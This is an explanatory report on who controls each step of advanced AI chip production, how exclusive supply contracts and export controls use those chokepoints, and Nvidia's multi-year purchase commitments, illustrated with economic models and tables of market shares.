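# Exclusive Supply Contracts and Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips

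## How an AI chip is made and who can withhold the parts

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. No company makes one from start to finish. The designer depends on other firms for software, printing machines, silicon, memory and assembly, and several of these have only one to three suppliers worldwide.

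Whoever controls such a step has some power over everybody further down the line. Companies use that power through contracts in which they reserve a supplier's future output, pay in advance, and sometimes bar the supplier from serving a rival. Governments use it through export licences, which determine who abroad may buy the chips or the equipment for making them. Both contracts and licences act on the same handful of factories. The United States has gone furthest with export licensing, mainly against China, and it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where much of the supply chain is located.

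### From design file to server

AI chips, such as those in Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, start as code that describes what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this code into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. At the 3-nanometre generation, a layout has to satisfy more than 25,000 manufacturing rules at once, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, and a mistake that forces a second attempt costs $50 million to $100 million and delays the chip by six to twelve months. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold over 85% of the EDA market. Foundries help them keep that share by specifying which checking tools a design must pass before they will manufacture it.

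A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies, small pieces that each contain a circuit. Labels such as "3 nanometre" mark generations of the process, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. TrendForce analysts reported in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* that AI processors have been moving from 4 to 3 nanometres since late 2025.

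TSMC took 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against about 6.4% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports these figures from the market tracker Counterpoint. *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (The Tribune, 2026) gives a similar TSMC share for the previous quarter, 72.5%, from a rival tracker, TrendForce. Both counts include many cheap, older chips. Epoch AI, a research group, puts TSMC's share at about 90% for the advanced processes that AI needs.

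Intel and Samsung can also make leading-edge chips. Both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were the two firms' own processors, and Counterpoint thinks Samsung must still raise its yield, the share of chips that work, before it can win many more advanced orders.

To print the finest layers, the foundry needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer using light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML makes about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. ASML in turn depends on 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and the mirrors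 come from one German firm, Carl Zeiss.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds data to the processor die, which would otherwise spend much of its time idle. HBM makers stack memory dies, connect them with tiny vertical wires, and supply the stack for mounting beside the processor, where many more channels can run between the two. HBM now accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, and three companies make 97% of all HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American.

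These shares change quickly. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. All three firms are cleared to supply HBM4, the generation that Vera Rubin uses, and analysts cited in The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race* expected SK Hynix to provide 60% to 70% of it. That estimate may already be out of date. Approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 was delayed, and the investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so the estimate is rough.

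Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC bonds the dies onto a silicon interposer, a slab of fine wiring that carries signals between them, then bonds the interposer onto the package base, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026). Intel's rival method, EMIB, replaces the full slab with small silicon bridges set into the base, which should make it cheaper. Intel is preparing the newest form, EMIB-T, for high-volume production to meet 2027 demand. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calls EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI chips and expects Google to use it in an upcoming TPU.

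Market shares for packaging are harder to find. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, forecast that CoWoS would make up 72% of this kind of capacity in 2026 and similar processes the other 28%. In the same forecast, DIGITIMES considered a shortage unlikely, but *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) still described advanced packaging as in short supply in March, so the split deserves some caution too.

Finally, the packaged chips go into servers. One Vera Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs with 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), and a data centre fills halls with these racks. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before.

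| Step | Leading suppliers and latest share | How long a newcomer has needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA: over 85% together (published May 2026) | Nobody has broken in; shares in most tools have held for about ten years | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| EUV lithography | ASML: 100% (April 2026) | About 17 years, from ASML's first test machine to volume production | The Korea Herald, ASML |
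| Foundry | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4%, SMIC 5% (Q3 2026) | More than 25 years in SMIC's case, and it is still behind | Lahiri |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Q2 2026) | About ten years for the pioneers; China's CXMT is three to four years behind them | Counterpoint Research, AI Frontiers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's CoWoS 72%, similar processes 28% (forecast for 2026) | About four years for an established firm, from the 2023 shortage to Intel's planned volume in 2027 | DIGITIMES, TrendForce |
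| Chip and server design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon: over 90% of CoWoS and HBM use (2025) | One to two years per design, if the other inputs are available | Epoch AI, Kundojjala and colleagues |

The times are only loosely comparable. SMIC was founded in 2000, and part of its lag comes from export controls, which have kept EUV machines out of China. Intel had been packaging chips for decades before anyone wanted an alternative to CoWoS.

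How easily an AI chip designer can get more supply also depends on which production step is short. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Much of the rest of the dies went into phones and PCs. AI chip designers who wanted more logic dies could therefore outbid phone makers, but for packaging and HBM they were competing almost entirely with each other. By the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were also full.

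### What makes a step a chokepoint

A shortage hurts every buyer. A chokepoint lets somebody choose which buyers it hurts. For a step in the supply chain to serve as one, four things have to be true:

1. **Need.** Users cannot make or run the product without the input, or can do so only at a much higher cost.
2. **Few holders.** The suppliers are few enough that all of them can refuse.
3. **Slow substitutes.** A replacement takes years to arrive.
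4. **Selective refusal.** The holder can tell one user from another, and a user who gets no supply cannot simply obtain it from one who does.

EUV machines come closest to passing all four tests, although the need for them is not absolute. Chinese chipmakers use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times, which gets them to about 7 nanometres for most of their advanced output and, they claim, near 3. The extra passes add expense and time at each layer. The head of South Korea's chip industry association calls EUV effectively indispensable below 7 nanometres, which seems right for profitable production.

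Only ASML supplies EUV lithography machines, and substitutes are very slow to develop. Nikon and Canon dominated lithography before EUV but never got EUV to work commercially. ASML showed its first test machine in 2001, according to IO+'s *China’s all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025), and by its own account shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, China has a prototype that produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters revealed it in late 2025; the official target for chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more likely. In autumn 2026 a Chinese startup showed a light source of about 15 watts. ASML's demonstration equipment had about 10 watts in 2007, eleven years before volume production, but the two firms measured at different points in the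 machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. A follower may well be quicker than ASML was, because it knows EUV can work, but the startup still needs another three to five years for the light source alone.

Selective refusal is hard to evade by reselling whole machines, because each one costs $200 million and the maker ships about 70 a year and knows where each one went. Parts are harder to control. The Chinese team took components from older ASML machines it found on the second-hand market, and the project also uses components that came up at auction.

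Memory does well on the first three tests. Every major AI chip uses HBM, and three firms make nearly all of it. HBM is a type of DRAM, a broader family of memory chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, took 9% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). CXMT does not yet appear in the HBM figures.

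HBM is hard to withhold from some buyers while selling it to others. A government can restrict the stacks without restricting processors, because the makers produce HBM separately and another company attaches it later. But the stacks are tiny and easy to stockpile. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese buyers took 7 million stacks from Samsung, worth over $1 billion, in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their start. That is roughly $150 per stack, so the price of one EUV machine would buy more than a million. After the controls began, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors, which could pass as permitted goods, so that customers in China could remove the memory.

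Finished chips are the hardest part of the supply chain to withhold from specific buyers, because the seller often doesn't know who owns or uses a chip after the first sale. A few designers supply most of the chips, which gives them leverage over buyers. A newcomer can design a chip in a year or two but then has to wait for the same silicon, memory and packaging as everyone else. But chips are much harder to track than the machines used to make them, partly because there are so many more of them. A single Vera Rubin rack holds about as many GPUs as ASML makes EUV machines in a year. A chip also fits in a suitcase, can be resold without losing performance, and can be rented over a network to a user on another continent.

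Design software and foundry work are easier to withhold, because a customer has to keep coming back to the supplier. Most design software licences now run for a fixed term, and a customer who stops paying loses access altogether. A foundry receives the full design before it makes anything. A front company can still lie about who the design is for, but the foundry can compare that claim with the design itself.

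Restrictions further upstream in the supply chain are easier to aim at the intended buyers but take longer to have an effect. A data centre denied chips has fewer of them that same year, while a chipmaker denied a new EUV machine feels the effect years later, when its rivals have moved on to the next generation.

### The firm and the state

Firms and governments both use these chokepoints, but for different purposes. A firm wants profit or secure supply. Nvidia signed its multi-year agreement with SK Hynix to develop and manufacture memory together so that it could secure its own HBM. If AMD or Google finds less left over, Nvidia may welcome that, but it does not need any particular rival to go without. Nvidia is also happy to have Samsung and Micron as suppliers, since three sellers bid against each other.

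A state that practises denial will give up revenue to keep a particular user from getting a part. This is harder with three suppliers than with one, because denial fails if SK Hynix and Micron refuse but Samsung sells. Washington therefore needs Seoul's cooperation in a way that Nvidia does not.

The revenue lost to export controls also belongs mostly to companies, not to the state that imposes the controls. Synopsys's sales in China, excluding a company it had bought, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year as export restrictions tightened and local software firms gained customers. Its managers told investors that the companies it may not sell to were looking for alternatives, typically Chinese ones. A firm in that position has a strong reason to lobby for looser rules, and the state has to keep refusing.

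How much a sales restriction hurts a supplier depends on the market. Software is never scarce, so Synopsys loses the income from any licence it cannot sell in China. Memory, however, is scarce in late 2026. Counterpoint analysts quoted in ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) say that buyers are scrambling for supply instead of haggling over the price, and that the main new factories will not start production until 2028. A memory maker that has to turn away a Chinese customer can therefore quickly sell the same stacks to someone else.

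## When control of an input gives power over its users

A memory maker that turns away a customer in a tight market loses little. The customer's loss depends on how much of the supply the refusing firms hold and how well the customer can manage with the rest. Economists have one formula for that loss and another for how much a dominant seller can charge the customers it serves. Several assumptions behind both formulas don't hold for AI chips, but the formulas still explain why holding 99% of an input gives so much more power than holding 90%.

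### What a cut-off costs

Suppose a chipmaker buys an input from several suppliers whose products are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily it switches between them: when one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others, the chipmaker buys about σ% less from that supplier relative to the others. Now suppliers that account for a share θ of its spending on the input refuse to sell. If σ is above 1 and the remaining suppliers keep their prices, the chipmaker's cost of getting the same use out of the input rises by a factor of

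(1 − θ)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The formula comes from *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), which applies it to a country's imports. The derivation starts from the price index P for the whole group of suppliers. In the standard model of substitution, P^(1 − σ) is a sum with one term per supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing the refusing suppliers' terms leaves 1 − θ of the sum, so P rises by the factor above.

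| Share of the input withheld | Cost factor, σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

When σ is 3, the factor falls from 10 to 3.2 as a rival's share of supply grows from 1% to 10%, but only to 2.3 as the share grows further to 19%. A chipmaker that got 1% of its supply from the rival has to stretch that source a hundredfold after the cut-off, while one that got 10% from the rival has to stretch it only tenfold.

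*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) applies the lesson to finance. A provider with even 10% of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure, so the small size of China's alternative to the Western financial system is less reassuring than US officials think. After 2014 Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which Clayton and colleagues think partly explains why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

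The formula also quantifies the damage that one uncooperative supplier can do. The three big HBM makers hold 97% of the market, which at σ = 3 gives a factor of 5.8. If Samsung, with 33%, kept selling, the factor would fall to about 1.7. These figures are only illustrative, because they use world shares instead of the target's own, which the formula requires, and because σ for HBM is a guess.

The cost to the user depends heavily on that guess. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. With those values, withholding 90% of supply raises the user's cost to 1.6 times its original level for goods and 19 times for finance. Their main estimates group all goods and non-financial services together, so they provide no information about AI chips in particular. Clayton and colleagues note that such broad categories can hide inputs that one country dominates, such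 as rare earths.

How the input is defined matters for the same reason. ASML makes all EUV machines, so its share is 100% and the factor is infinite. But if the input is defined as any machine that can print a 7-nanometre chip, China's older DUV machines count as a poor substitute, and the factor is large but finite.

An input's price affects the user's total cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, so if HBM became 3.2 times as expensive and each chip needed the same amount, the chip would cost about twice as much to produce. The same price rise for an input that makes up 2% of the cost would add about 4%. A small share of the cost protects the user only if the input is still available, because running out of a part with no substitute stops production even if the part is cheap.

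Domestic production further reduces the harm. Clayton and colleagues assume that domestic products replace foreign ones about half as readily as foreign products replace each other. On that assumption, the overall cost of the input would rise 1.6-fold for a country that already spends half its budget for it at home, compared with 3.2-fold for a country that imports everything (again with 90% of imports withheld and σ at 3).

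### Before and after users adapt

The elasticity of substitution for a product rises as users have more time to adjust. In the week after a cut-off, a chip designer can do little except look for leftover stock. In a year it can redesign the chip around another supplier's memory, and in ten years somebody may have built a new factory. This corresponds to moving right along a row of the table. With 90% of supply withheld, the factor falls from 10 to 3.2 and then to 1.6 as users find alternatives.

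Clayton and colleagues assume that the user has already rearranged its purchases as well as it can. They describe their estimates as medium-run and leave the time it takes to build new capacity to later research. This omission is serious for chips because a new supplier can need a decade, so the early damage is probably larger than their method would show.

Stockpiles delay that damage, whatever the value of σ. Chinese buyers gained time by stockpiling HBM before the 2024 controls began. A data centre that can no longer buy chips can also keep using the ones it has, whereas a bank that loses access to a payment system cannot make payments that day. A ban on sales therefore slows the growth of computing power without removing existing capacity. Its effect is greatest after the stockpiles run out and before substitutes arrive.

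Users also start to adapt as soon as they see a cut-off coming. In 2018 the United States decided to bar ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from its suppliers, which appears to have made China's government reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers, according to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). Clayton and colleagues later used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for reactions to government pressure. They found that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by raising domestic research and development, while Western firms mostly reported that they had complied and cut sales. Managers' accounts to investors are a reasonable guide to spending, but research spending may not lead to working chips, and these accounts don't measure China's actual output.

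A government can also try to keep σ low. In an earlier model, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across several economic relationships. Chip controls can combine restrictions in this way. A country that loses access to AI chips will try to make its own, which will take much longer if it also cannot buy the machines for making them.

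### Charging more instead of refusing

A supplier with a large share can also serve everybody and raise its price. The usual model has one dominant firm and a group of smaller rivals that take the market price as given. When the dominant firm raises the price by 1%, buyers cut their total purchases by ε% (the market elasticity) and the rivals increase their output by η% (their supply elasticity). The dominant firm bears both losses. If its market share is s, its own sales fall by

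(ε + (1 − s) × η) / s

per cent. This is its residual elasticity. The most profitable margin, measured as the part of the price above the cost of one more unit, is 1 divided by that number.

Suppose ε is 1.2 and η is 2. A firm with 90% of the market has a residual elasticity of 1.4 / 0.9, or about 1.56, and a profit-maximizing margin of 64%. At 60% of the market, the elasticity is 3.33 and the margin is 30%. Losing a third of its market share more than halves the firm's margin, though 30% is still comfortable.

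If the rivals' factories are full, η is zero, and the firm with 60% can take a margin of 50%. Market share alone is a poor guide to market power. Landes and Posner examined these determinants of market power in 1981, and Kaplow (1982), in *The Accuracy of Traditional Market Power Analysis and a Direct Adjustment Alternative*, replied that courts usually weighed such factors by intuition. Mayo and his colleagues later fitted the model to AT&T's long-distance business after the company's break-up. They concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power, which can be true of a dominant firm if its rivals can expand easily.

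TSMC fits this model fairly well, since it has 75% of contract chipmaking revenue and its rivals are much smaller. With the same elasticities, its most profitable margin would be 44% if rivals could expand and about 63% if they could not. The HBM market fits badly because all three makers are large enough to affect the price.

Pricing power is also limited. In this example, even a firm with the whole market could charge at most six times its cost, because a higher price would lose it too many sales. The loss from a complete cut-off has no such limit, at least in theory. A seller can still do well with a rival that holds 10% of the market, but that rival is a serious problem for a government that wants to deny someone the input.

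### Raising rivals' costs

Firms can also use suppliers to raise their competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a firm drives competitors out by reducing their revenue. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) turns the idea into a test for antitrust cases. A court should ask whether a contract unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether this lets the firm raise its own price above the competitive level.

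Their clearest example is the American aluminium company Alcoa, which reportedly got power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium makers. Some of these power companies reportedly sold no electricity to Alcoa, so it was paying them only to exclude its rivals.

Krattenmaker and Salop describe four ways in which such deals can raise costs:

- A buyer ties up the cheapest suppliers, and competitors have to use dearer ones. A group of railways did this with the bridges over the Mississippi at St Louis.
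- A buyer takes so much of an input off the market that the price of the remainder rises. It may do this by purchasing more than it needs.
- A buyer gets several suppliers to charge its competitors more, and in effect organises a cartel for them.
- A buyer ties up enough suppliers that the few left over can easily collude. With three HBM makers, tying up two would leave everybody else facing a monopolist.

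Many exclusive deals don't give the buyer this power. If a chip designer moves all its memory orders from Samsung to SK Hynix, its competitors lose access to some SK Hynix stacks, but they can buy the stacks that Samsung would have sold to the designer. Making an input more expensive for competitors also achieves little if it is a very small part of their costs. Krattenmaker and Salop give the example of a part that goes from $1 to $2 in a product whose other inputs cost $1,000. Even a large rise in some competitors' costs gives no power over price if others can still expand or enter the market.

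A buyer that buys too much drives up the price it pays. A long-term, fixed-price contract protects it from this, as does needing less of the input than its competitors. Many buyers also have an innocent reason to sign, which is to secure their supply. As of 1986, Krattenmaker and Salop knew of no court that had condemned a buyer merely for purchasing goods it went on to use. A chip designer that reserves packaging capacity and fills it is doing much the same.

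### Weaponised interdependence

Governments seldom build the chokepoints they use. Farrell and Newman argue that companies seeking efficiency create networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. New users join the hub that already has the most users, and the hub learns more from its many connections than its rivals can. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it for security purposes, which Farrell and Newman call weaponised interdependence.

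A state with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if it also has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies could both monitor banks through SWIFT and exclude them from it. On the internet, the United States could collect huge amounts of data from American companies, but it had no institutions for making them cut other countries off.

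Both effects are possible in the chip industry, since ASML and TSMC know things about their customers that are useful to a government too. But both companies are foreign, so Washington's authority over them is partly indirect. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger to American power will come from allies who decide that Washington is abusing it, since allies control some hubs and could build alternatives to others. In their estimates for an American-led coalition that includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the euro area, Clayton and colleagues assume that its members act together.

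Another difference from finance weakens control over chips in the long run. SWIFT is valuable because nearly every bank uses it, so a rival network needs many banks to switch together. An EUV machine works just as well if nobody else owns one. China could therefore benefit from building its own, which is a very hard engineering problem, without having to persuade other countries to adopt it.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its place in a network. Clayton and colleagues measure power as the gap between what a target has if it complies and what it has if it refuses and loses the input. A demand that harms the target by more than this gap will fail. Targets respond by building alternatives in advance, and in their simplest model every country ends up cutting itself off completely,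 which leaves all of them worse off. The dominant country can do better by committing to limited demands, because others then have less reason to leave.

That solution works only if the target believes that good behaviour will keep the supply coming. A government that wants a rival never to have the best AI chips cannot promise that. The target's response then depends partly on its domestic politics, and *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticises Farrell and Newman for neglecting those politics and explaining the response by the target's network position. The criticism seems fair for China, where spending on domestic chips is both a political and a commercial choice.

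### When money does not buy more supply

Both formulas assume that a user who pays enough can buy more from the remaining sellers. In late 2026 this is often untrue of AI chips, because advanced foundry capacity and memory are both in short supply. Suppliers ration what they have, and a buyer without an allocation may be unable to get any at a reasonable price.

If the refusing suppliers make 90 of the 100 units sold in a market each year, a country that wants 20 could get at most the other 10, and only by outbidding every other buyer. If other buyers have already reserved 7 of those, it gets 3, which would be enough for a small country that wanted only 3. Clayton and colleagues assume that the target is too small to affect prices, and their point about a 10% rival concerns small and medium-sized economies. China wants far too many AI chips to fit either description.

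For a buyer of that size, a new rival's first units weaken the cut-off no more than later units do. An increase in the rival's output from 1 unit to 10 gives the country 9 more units, and so does an increase from 10 to 19. Denial still weakens as substitute supply grows, but more gradually than the cost formula implies.

Rationing also lets a firm harm a rival without raising the rival's costs. If a designer reserves extra packaging capacity in a year when total capacity cannot grow, another designer gets less and has fewer chips to sell, even if the price stays the same. A court applying Krattenmaker and Salop's first question, about competitors' costs, would miss much of this harm unless it also counted the lost sales. The margin formula also understates the supplier's power, because a supplier that holds its price below what buyers would pay can still choose which of them to supply.

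Once new factories ease the shortage, prices should again play a larger part in determining who gets chips. A refused customer will find it easier to buy from a supplier still willing to sell, and the supplier that refused will find it harder to replace the sale.

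## Exclusive supply, prepayment and reserved capacity

A supplier that has to ration its output usually serves customers with contracts first. Chip designers who want memory or packaging in 2027 have therefore spent 2026 signing contracts for it. These contracts differ in how much supply they leave for other buyers and in who loses money if demand for AI is lower than expected.

### The terms, from strongest to weakest

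An exclusive contract bars a supplier from serving the buyer's rivals at any price, or bars a buyer from using the supplier's rivals. Whoever gives up its other partners bears most of the risk, because it has no alternative if the relationship goes badly. ASML and Zeiss are close to exclusive in both directions. ASML buys the optics for its lithography machines only from Zeiss, and Zeiss sells such optics only to ASML. A new maker of EUV machines would need another source of mirrors, and no other company sells mirrors that are good enough.

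A buyer can also take an equity stake in its supplier. In 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics business, and promised about €760 million more for research and factories. A shareholder loses money if the supplier does badly, but its stake doesn't necessarily stop the supplier from selling to others. In 2012 ASML's three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion and put another €1.4 billion into its research. They did so mainly to share the risk of developing EUV machines, which all three needed but which were late and very expensive. They got almost no voting rights, and ASML remained free to sell the resulting technology to every chipmaker.

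Under co-development, engineers from the supplier and the buyer design a part together, so that it suits the buyer's product and is ready when the product is. Both firms bear the risk that the design fails. Rivals can normally buy a standard version of the part, though perhaps later or with a worse fit.

A buyer who prepays puts its own money at risk. If the factory is late, the buyer has in effect lent money to a struggling supplier. Nvidia is paying Amkor, a packaging and testing company, $1.5 billion in advance to expand its plant in Arizona, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Commits $1.5B to Expand Amkor's U.S. Advanced Packaging*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* reports that Nvidia also agreed to pay KYEC, which tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips, $1.1 billion to reserve capacity at a new American site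 that costs $1.4 billion in total. When the money pays for a new factory, rivals can still buy whatever they could before, but they have little claim on the new output.

Take-or-pay terms oblige the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't want the goods, which moves the risk of weak demand from the supplier to the buyer. Rivals can buy what the contract doesn't cover and anything the buyer resells. Nvidia itself offers such terms to help small cloud companies borrow. It promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it, and in return takes a share of the rental income above the guaranteed minimum, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

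A capacity reservation sets aside part of a supplier's future output for one buyer, and rivals can buy the rest. Without a prepayment or a take-or-pay clause, the supplier bears most of the risk, because its machines may sit idle if the buyer orders less than it reserved. A right of first refusal is weaker still, because the supplier only has to offer capacity to the holder before selling to someone else, or let the holder match another buyer's offer. The holder can decline, so it risks almost nothing. The supplier may get fewer bids, because other buyers don't want to spend months negotiating a deal that the holder can then take.

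This ranking leaves out quantity. A buyer that reserves all of a factory's output has an exclusive contract in practice. Nvidia reportedly reserved the full capacity of a Wistron server plant in Taiwan in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly books entire server plant capacity through 2026*, although neither firm confirmed it. Reserving half the output of a sole supplier can also harm rivals more than an exclusive deal with one of ten suppliers.

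### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia combines most of these terms and regularly reports how much it has promised to buy. In October 2025 its supply-related commitments were $50.3 billion, according to a copy of its results on Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, with most of the increase going to memory. By late October the commitments had reached $390 billion, which Nvidia again attributed mainly to multi-year memory purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

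Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2028 is roughly the calendar year 2027.

| Purchases due in | As of 26 July 2026 | As of 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

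Nearly all of the growth between July and October was for fiscal 2028. Nvidia must have made more than $111 billion in new commitments, because the total rose by that amount even after goods received during the quarter dropped out of it.

Nvidia's $203 billion of purchase commitments is about what its forecast implies it will spend on the goods it sells in fiscal 2028. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, which would bring fiscal 2027 to about $424 billion, and then growth of 75%, to roughly $740 billion in fiscal 2028. It also expects a gross margin of 72% to 73%, so the goods sold that year should cost it $200 billion to $208 billion. The match is partly a coincidence, since some of the purchases will become stock for the following year and the cost of sales includes items outside these contracts. But if revenue grew by 30% instead, the goods would cost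 about $150 billion, and Nvidia would have some $50 billion of purchases it did not need that year.

Nvidia could perhaps postpone some of those purchases, but the published totals don't show how many. It would have surplus memory only if AI demand weakened. Other buyers would probably have a surplus then too, so reselling it would be harder than it would be today, when memory is scarce and buyers are easy to find.

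Nvidia has already paid for purchases it could not use. In 2025 the US government began to require export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's suppliers still expected payment. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations, according to Game Industry Library (2025), and recovered only $180 million of it in the next quarter.

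Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told senior managers in August 2026 that he was concerned about the volumes of wafers and memory the company had promised to buy while its largest customers were turning to other chips. The Wall Street Journal reported the meeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Nvidia nevertheless added another $111 billion in commitments by late October.

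### Signed, intended and reported

Companies often announce these deals before they finish negotiating them. A letter of intent records what two firms plan to do, and normally either can still withdraw.

In July, Nvidia (2026) announced letters of intent with SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix. They cover a long-term supply of memory, joint development of new generations of HBM, and a data centre of up to two gigawatts that SK Telecom would fill with Nvidia equipment. The firms valued the plan at more than $500 billion but did not say how much was for memory. Nvidia expects about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt from its newest systems, so the data centre might bring it $80 billion at two gigawatts. Memory could account for much of the remainder, though that is a guess.

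It is also unclear how the letters relate to the jump in Nvidia's commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) includes the SK Hynix deal in the July total, but Nvidia names no supplier when it explains the figure. The firms announced the letters only two days before the quarter ended, and a plan either side can abandon does not normally count as a purchase commitment. So either the firms had a binding contract by then, or most of the increase came from other memory deals.

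OpenAI made a similar move in October 2025, when it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres. The target was 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, which press reports estimated at up to 40% of world output. This was not an order, and OpenAI lacked profits on Nvidia's scale to pay for it. Nvidia's letters are easier to follow up because the company must report its total commitments every quarter. If it turns the SK Hynix letter into a contract, the purchases should appear in that total.

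Several smaller deals are firmer. Nvidia's agreements with Amkor, for packaging in Arizona and South Korea, are worth nearly $3 billion and include prepayments, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). Nvidia is also investing billions in SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, which will reserve more of its capacity for Nvidia by mid-2029. Nvidia (2026) announced in November that Kinsus, which makes the substrates that packaged chips sit on, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. The new capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

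The largest claims about reserved capacity rest on press reports. Analysts and trade publications commonly put Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging at over half, and Tom's Hardware called it the "vast majority" in 2025, but neither Nvidia nor TSMC has confirmed a number. DIGITIMES described a severe packaging shortage in April. TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026) cites South Korean press reports that Samsung has committed about 70% of its memory capacity through 2031 to long-term agreements with customers that include Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. That figure covers all types of memory, so the share for HBM may be higher or lower.

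| Deal | What the buyer gets | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Amkor, July and October 2026 | New packaging capacity, for nearly $3 billion | Signed | Supply Chain Market |
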